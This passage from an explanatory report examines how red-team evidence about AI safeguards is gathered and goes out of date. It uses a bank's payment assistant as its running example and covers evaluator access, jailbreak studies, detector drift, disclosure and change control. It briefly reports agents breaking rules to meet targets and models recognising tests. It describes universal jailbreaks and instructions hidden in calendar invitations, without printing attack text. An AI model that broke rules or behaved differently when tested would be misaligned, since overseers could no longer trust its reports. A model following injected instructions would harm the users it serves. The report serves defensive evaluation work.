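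For tests with repeated attempts, OpenAI also suggests considering the expected cost per success, which resembles FAR.AI's price per jailbreak. A low success rate offers little protection if each success earns the attacker far more than it costs.

### Who should run the attacks?

A developer's own testers know the system well and can see its internal workings. They can also test early enough for engineers to change the design. But they work for a company that wants to release the product, and readers usually learn only what the company chooses to publish.

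An outside contractor is more independent, but it may hesitate to upset a client who could hire it again. The contract can also limit what the contractor sees and reports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not enough time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. It also criticises the EU Code for asking for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

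The Code does give examples, suggesting that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations and that access may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders could use that version to run the undefended half of a before-and-after test. However, the developer largely decides what is appropriate, so the criticism still applies.

The Code requires independent external evaluations unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and failed to find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its responsible disclosure rules, and it normally may not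 delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Access can greatly affect what outside testers find. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. They used OpenAI's own coding tool to build software that applied the jailbreak automatically across a series of requests. OpenAI also warns that giving testers too large a budget can exaggerate the risk. That is reasonable, but developers have an interest in keeping the budget small, so someone else should have a say in setting it.

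In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

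Embedded assessors can see how a company reached its result, including tests it ran but did not publish. They could check, for example, whether the company tested only the defence it reported or picked the best of twenty. The value of their reports will depend partly on what the company redacts. A company can protect the public by redacting the text of an attack, but if it also redacts the success rate, it could hide the main finding. Each report should therefore mark every redaction and give the general reason for it.

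The METR staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a public authority with a legal right to inspect. The EU's 2026 regulation gives the AI Office powers closer to an examiner's. The office can inspect companies' premises, appoint independent experts and order companies to provide access to their AI systems. These powers mainly cover systems built by the same company or corporate group that developed the underlying model.

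### The four questions applied to the bank

Suppose the bank is in the EU, under the European Central Bank's direct supervision, and rents its model from an American company.

DORA requires the bank to test the assistant every year, because the assistant makes payments and so supports a critical function. The tests must be appropriate and may include penetration tests. If the bank's supervisor selects the bank for threat-led testing, the red team might attack the assistant too, although it could choose an easier way in. Article 15 of the AI Act would probably apply from December 2027 if the bank also used the assistant to assess customers' credit, but making payments would not be enough to trigger it. Article 55 applies to the model's developer if the model is powerful enough, but the bank would learn little about forged invoices from tests of whether the model helps people with weapons.

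None of these laws requires the bank to attack the old assistant as well as the new one. The bank needs those first 200 attacks only if it wants to say how much the defence helped.

The bank's own staff may run the yearly tests if they are independent enough of the people who built the assistant. For a threat-led test, the bank has to hire outside testers. It should also negotiate permission to test the model in its contract with the supplier, because a red team allowed to attack only the bank's own software could miss the weakness a fraudster would use.

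No regulator has set a maximum attack success rate for such an assistant, so a rate of 12% or 5% neither passes nor fails a legal test. The bank has to choose its own limit, such as the $150,000 a year in its safety case, and justify that limit to its supervisor.

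## How long does the evidence stay valid?

The bank's test covers one version of its assistant, attacked by particular people during one fortnight. The bank will rely on the result for months, while the supplier updates the model, fraudsters learn new methods and the bank's staff give the assistant more to do. The test doesn't show how long its result will stay valid, so the bank has to work out which changes would undermine it and how to notice them.

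### What makes a passed test go out of date

The most obvious reason evidence goes out of date is a new model, and newer models are not always harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 existing jailbreak methods generally succeeded less often against newer Llama and GPT models. This is good evidence that known attacks become less effective, but developers may have trained the newer models to resist those methods. Franco, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that weaknesses also change from model to model. Opus 4.8 sometimes helped with ransomware and software exploits, which both Fable models almost never did, but Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of persuasive requests about psychological manipulation.

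A newer model can break rules more often than its predecessor, even when nobody attacks it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents ordinary work with demanding targets and counted how often the agents broke rules to meet them. From the previous model to the current one, the rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in the other four.

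Changing a system's settings can also invalidate earlier evidence. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares 15 models and reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on than with it off. If the bank tested its assistant in such a mode and later switched it off to save money, the old result would no longer apply. Adding tools has a similar effect, because an assistant that can read calendars can also read instructions hidden in a meeting invitation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole combination of agent and tools, including whether people can interrupt it. A test bounds a system's behaviour only under the test's conditions, and recent models often recognise that they are being tested.

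A defence can weaken even if its owner changes nothing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the months that followed. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They assumed that attackers were not targeting this detector, so a determined attacker might have beaten it sooner.

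Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless will then be retrained on that wrong label.

New attacks may also explain some sudden falls in published scores. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the security scores of three Qwen3.5 models fell by 11 to 18 points between editions. Anyone can download these models, and a downloaded copy does not change, so the most likely causes are newer attacks or different scoring.

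Evidence can also expire within days. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted access three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the jailbreak had been dealt with. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, but that result is not evidence about the version released in June.

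Attackers may become more numerous or more skilled. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Automated attack programs also let unskilled people try methods that once required an expert. If the bank's safety case assumes 2,000 attempts a year by amateurs, either change would undermine it even if the assistant stayed the same.

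### One model, several deployments

The same model may be available elsewhere with different defences. While Fable 5 was on public sale, Anthropic offered trusted organisations Claude Mythos, which the newsletter describes as the same model without safeguards. Testing one would provide little evidence about the security of the other. The difference is greatest when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer can no longer monitor users, block accounts or update filters on the downloaded copies, so evidence about those defences does not apply to them.

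In June 2026, the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, instead of once per model. It also recommends giving vetted scientists special access, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions for them. That oversight needs its own test because it replaces defences that the public version still has.

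GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. This gap is serious because those parts are the most likely to differ between deployments. The bank should therefore ask its supplier which defences come with the service it rents, as well as which model the service uses.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI's leaderboard includes a before-and-after comparison. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later, using combinations of known jailbreak techniques. When an expert chose the combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. In the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), Grok 4.5 had about as many or more. It also had more universal jailbreaks overall when a program chose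 the combinations at random.

A single score would hide this pattern. The expert's combinations produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so ten fewer in biology would hardly change the total. Someone who saw only the total could miss that a weakness that might help people make biological weapons had disappeared. A press release that mentioned only biology would be just as misleading, because someone trying to build a bomb had at least about as many ways past the safeguards as before.

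If the ten biology jailbreaks were independent, and the same combinations were used on both models, a result this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.002. The evidence is weaker if all ten were versions of one idea. The automated judge also missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. A count of zero therefore doesn't rule out attacks that work on most requests. People had checked the judge on responses from Grok 4.3 but not from Grok 4.5, so a change in writing style could also have affected the count.

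The comparison also doesn't show what caused the fall. Timm and colleagues allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers, with a limit of 30,000 tokens instead of 8,192, but fewer than 0.1% of the answers under the lower limit may have been cut short. A larger problem is that a new release can change the model, its safety training and its filters at once. Either a new biology filter or safety training that concentrated on biology could explain the results. To find out which, the developer, SpaceXAI, would have to attack Grok 4.5 with each new defence switched off in turn. A company that wants to copy the successful defence needs to know the cause, though a customer choosing between the two versions may not.

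The same test could not detect an improvement in Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because it found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It found none for their successors either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that comparing a model with its predecessor also doesn't show whether the newer model is secure.

### Old attacks and fresh ones

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests, called regression tests, after every change to check that they have not broken anything that used to work. The bank's set should include every attack it has ever fixed, because an old attack can work on a newer model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unaltered on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer could have found this before release by running that jailbreak once.

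A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to stop them. Franco made almost 47,000 attempts on each of two models with ready-made disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The adaptive search attacks in the same study succeeded far more often, so a company that reran only the disguises would greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

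Testers can slow this loss by keeping the test set secret. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, forbids companies to train on its tests and puts hidden markers in them to help detect leaks. It reports only summary scores, so that developers can't target particular tasks.

The bank also needs attacks that nobody had thought of when it built the set. Gray Swan combines the two approaches by running each new model on private benchmarks and collecting attacks through public competitions. If this year's attacks succeed more often than last year's, the bank can't tell from that alone whether the assistant has become weaker or the attackers have improved.

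*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. The researchers developed attacks against each generation of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the older and newer generations. Suppose the bank did the same and found that last year's attacks succeeded 5% of the time on both versions of its assistant, while this year's succeeded 12% of the time on both. The attackers would have improved, and the assistant would be about as strong as before. If this year's attacks worked much better on the new version than on the old one, the new version might be weaker, or the attacks might be better suited to it. The bank can make this comparison only if it keeps a working copy of the old version, which its supplier may not allow.

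The Gemma researchers ran their search only three times per model. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every result for one model is higher than every result for the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. The bank would need more runs to be confident of a difference.

### Finding out about new jailbreaks

A developer can retest for a new jailbreak only if it knows about it. Bug bounties help, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the wider system for reporting jailbreaks is broken, and identify three faults:

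- Many developers have no official channel for reports.
- Existing programmes usually require strict non-disclosure agreements.
- Developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers who are accepted into the programme and agree to keep their findings secret. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

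Secrecy is useful because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers. But an agreement with no end date also keeps the information from other developers whose models have the same weakness, and from customers such as the bank. The bank could keep relying on a test that its supplier already knew was out of date.

The article proposes that researchers be free to warn governments and other affected developers at once, and to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. It also calls for published grading rules and year-round reporting channels. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive and assess reports, warn every affected company and publish how long each fix took. Computer security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports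 about AI systems to CERT/CC.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the article draws on direct experience but comes from people with a stake in how outside testing works. Its main proposals look practical. Anthropic already has a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers warn other companies, although it doesn't pay the researchers.

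### Acting before risk crosses the threshold

Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process, and their imaginary developer follows three policies to keep it current:

1. Test the assistant before release, and don't release it if the estimated risk is above the threshold.
2. Keep testing while people are using it, with red-teamers who can search for months and buy jailbreaks on black markets.
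3. Act before risk crosses the threshold, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Under the third policy, the developer has to forecast how high risk could rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly failed, because it needs up to a month to respond. If the forecast stays below the threshold, the developer has time to make repairs; otherwise it must act immediately, even though current risk is still acceptable. One version of the claim in the safety case gives the developer a month after it identifies risk *above* the threshold, which could allow a month of unacceptable risk. The version in the summary is safer because the month starts when the developer finds that risk is rising *towards* the threshold.

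To check whether a month was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices starting harmful projects at different times, then had a universal jailbreak suddenly appear. Because the projects were slow, risk took three months to cross the threshold. A developer who needs one month to respond would therefore have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months depend on invented figures. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. A free jailbreak that spread on social media could attract many more people and leave the developer less time. The paper suggests that developers rehearse their response before release, which would at least show whether they can respond within a month.

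GovAI similarly wants developers to explain how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. It also recommends that they state how they will strengthen safeguards as models become more helpful to biological attackers *within* a risk tier. Otherwise, a developer could keep the same defences from the bottom of a tier to the top, even though the danger had grown considerably.

The bank has much less time to respond than Clymer and colleagues' developer, so it has to rely on payment limits to contain the first losses. It can use fraud records to decide when to retest. In its safety case, the bank expects 100 successful frauds a year, or about eight a month. Suppose it investigated whenever there were 15 or more in a month. If frauds were independent, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled, the bank would have about a 70% chance of noticing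 in the first month. A rise could mean that the defence had weakened or that more people were attacking, so the bank should also record failed attempts.

The bank could write its triggers into the safety case:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its settings | Run the regression set on the old and new versions, then make fresh attacks on the new one |
| The bank adds a tool or raises a payment limit | Update the threat model and loss estimate, and attack the new feature before customers can use it |
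| Someone reports a jailbreak for the same family of models | Try it at once, with variations, and restrict payments if it works |
| At least 15 frauds succeed in a month | Investigate, and restrict payments until the cause is known |
| Six months pass without any other trigger | Hold a new campaign with different testers |

The six-month limit is a judgement, not a calculated safe period. Piet and colleagues left a detector unchanged and it became much worse within nine months, so a limit of several years would be hard to defend.

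### How medicine and finance handle changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires the manufacturer of a medical device to seek new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, but not before making minor changes. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, a plan for AI software should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan.

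The bank and its supplier could agree on something similar, allowing routine model updates that pass a specified set of attacks. Such a plan covers only changes that someone foresaw, so it would not help when a new attack appears and the product stays the same. For connected medical devices, US law addresses that problem separately by requiring manufacturers to fix known, unacceptable weaknesses on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. FDA guidance also recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year.

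Besides the yearly tests and the threat-led tests at least every three years, DORA requires all but the smallest European financial firms to assess the risk of each major change to their systems. Firms must also record, test and approve changes in a controlled way. These rules help the bank only if it knows a change has happened. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before updating the model or its filters, and to keep the old version available long enough for the bank to test both.
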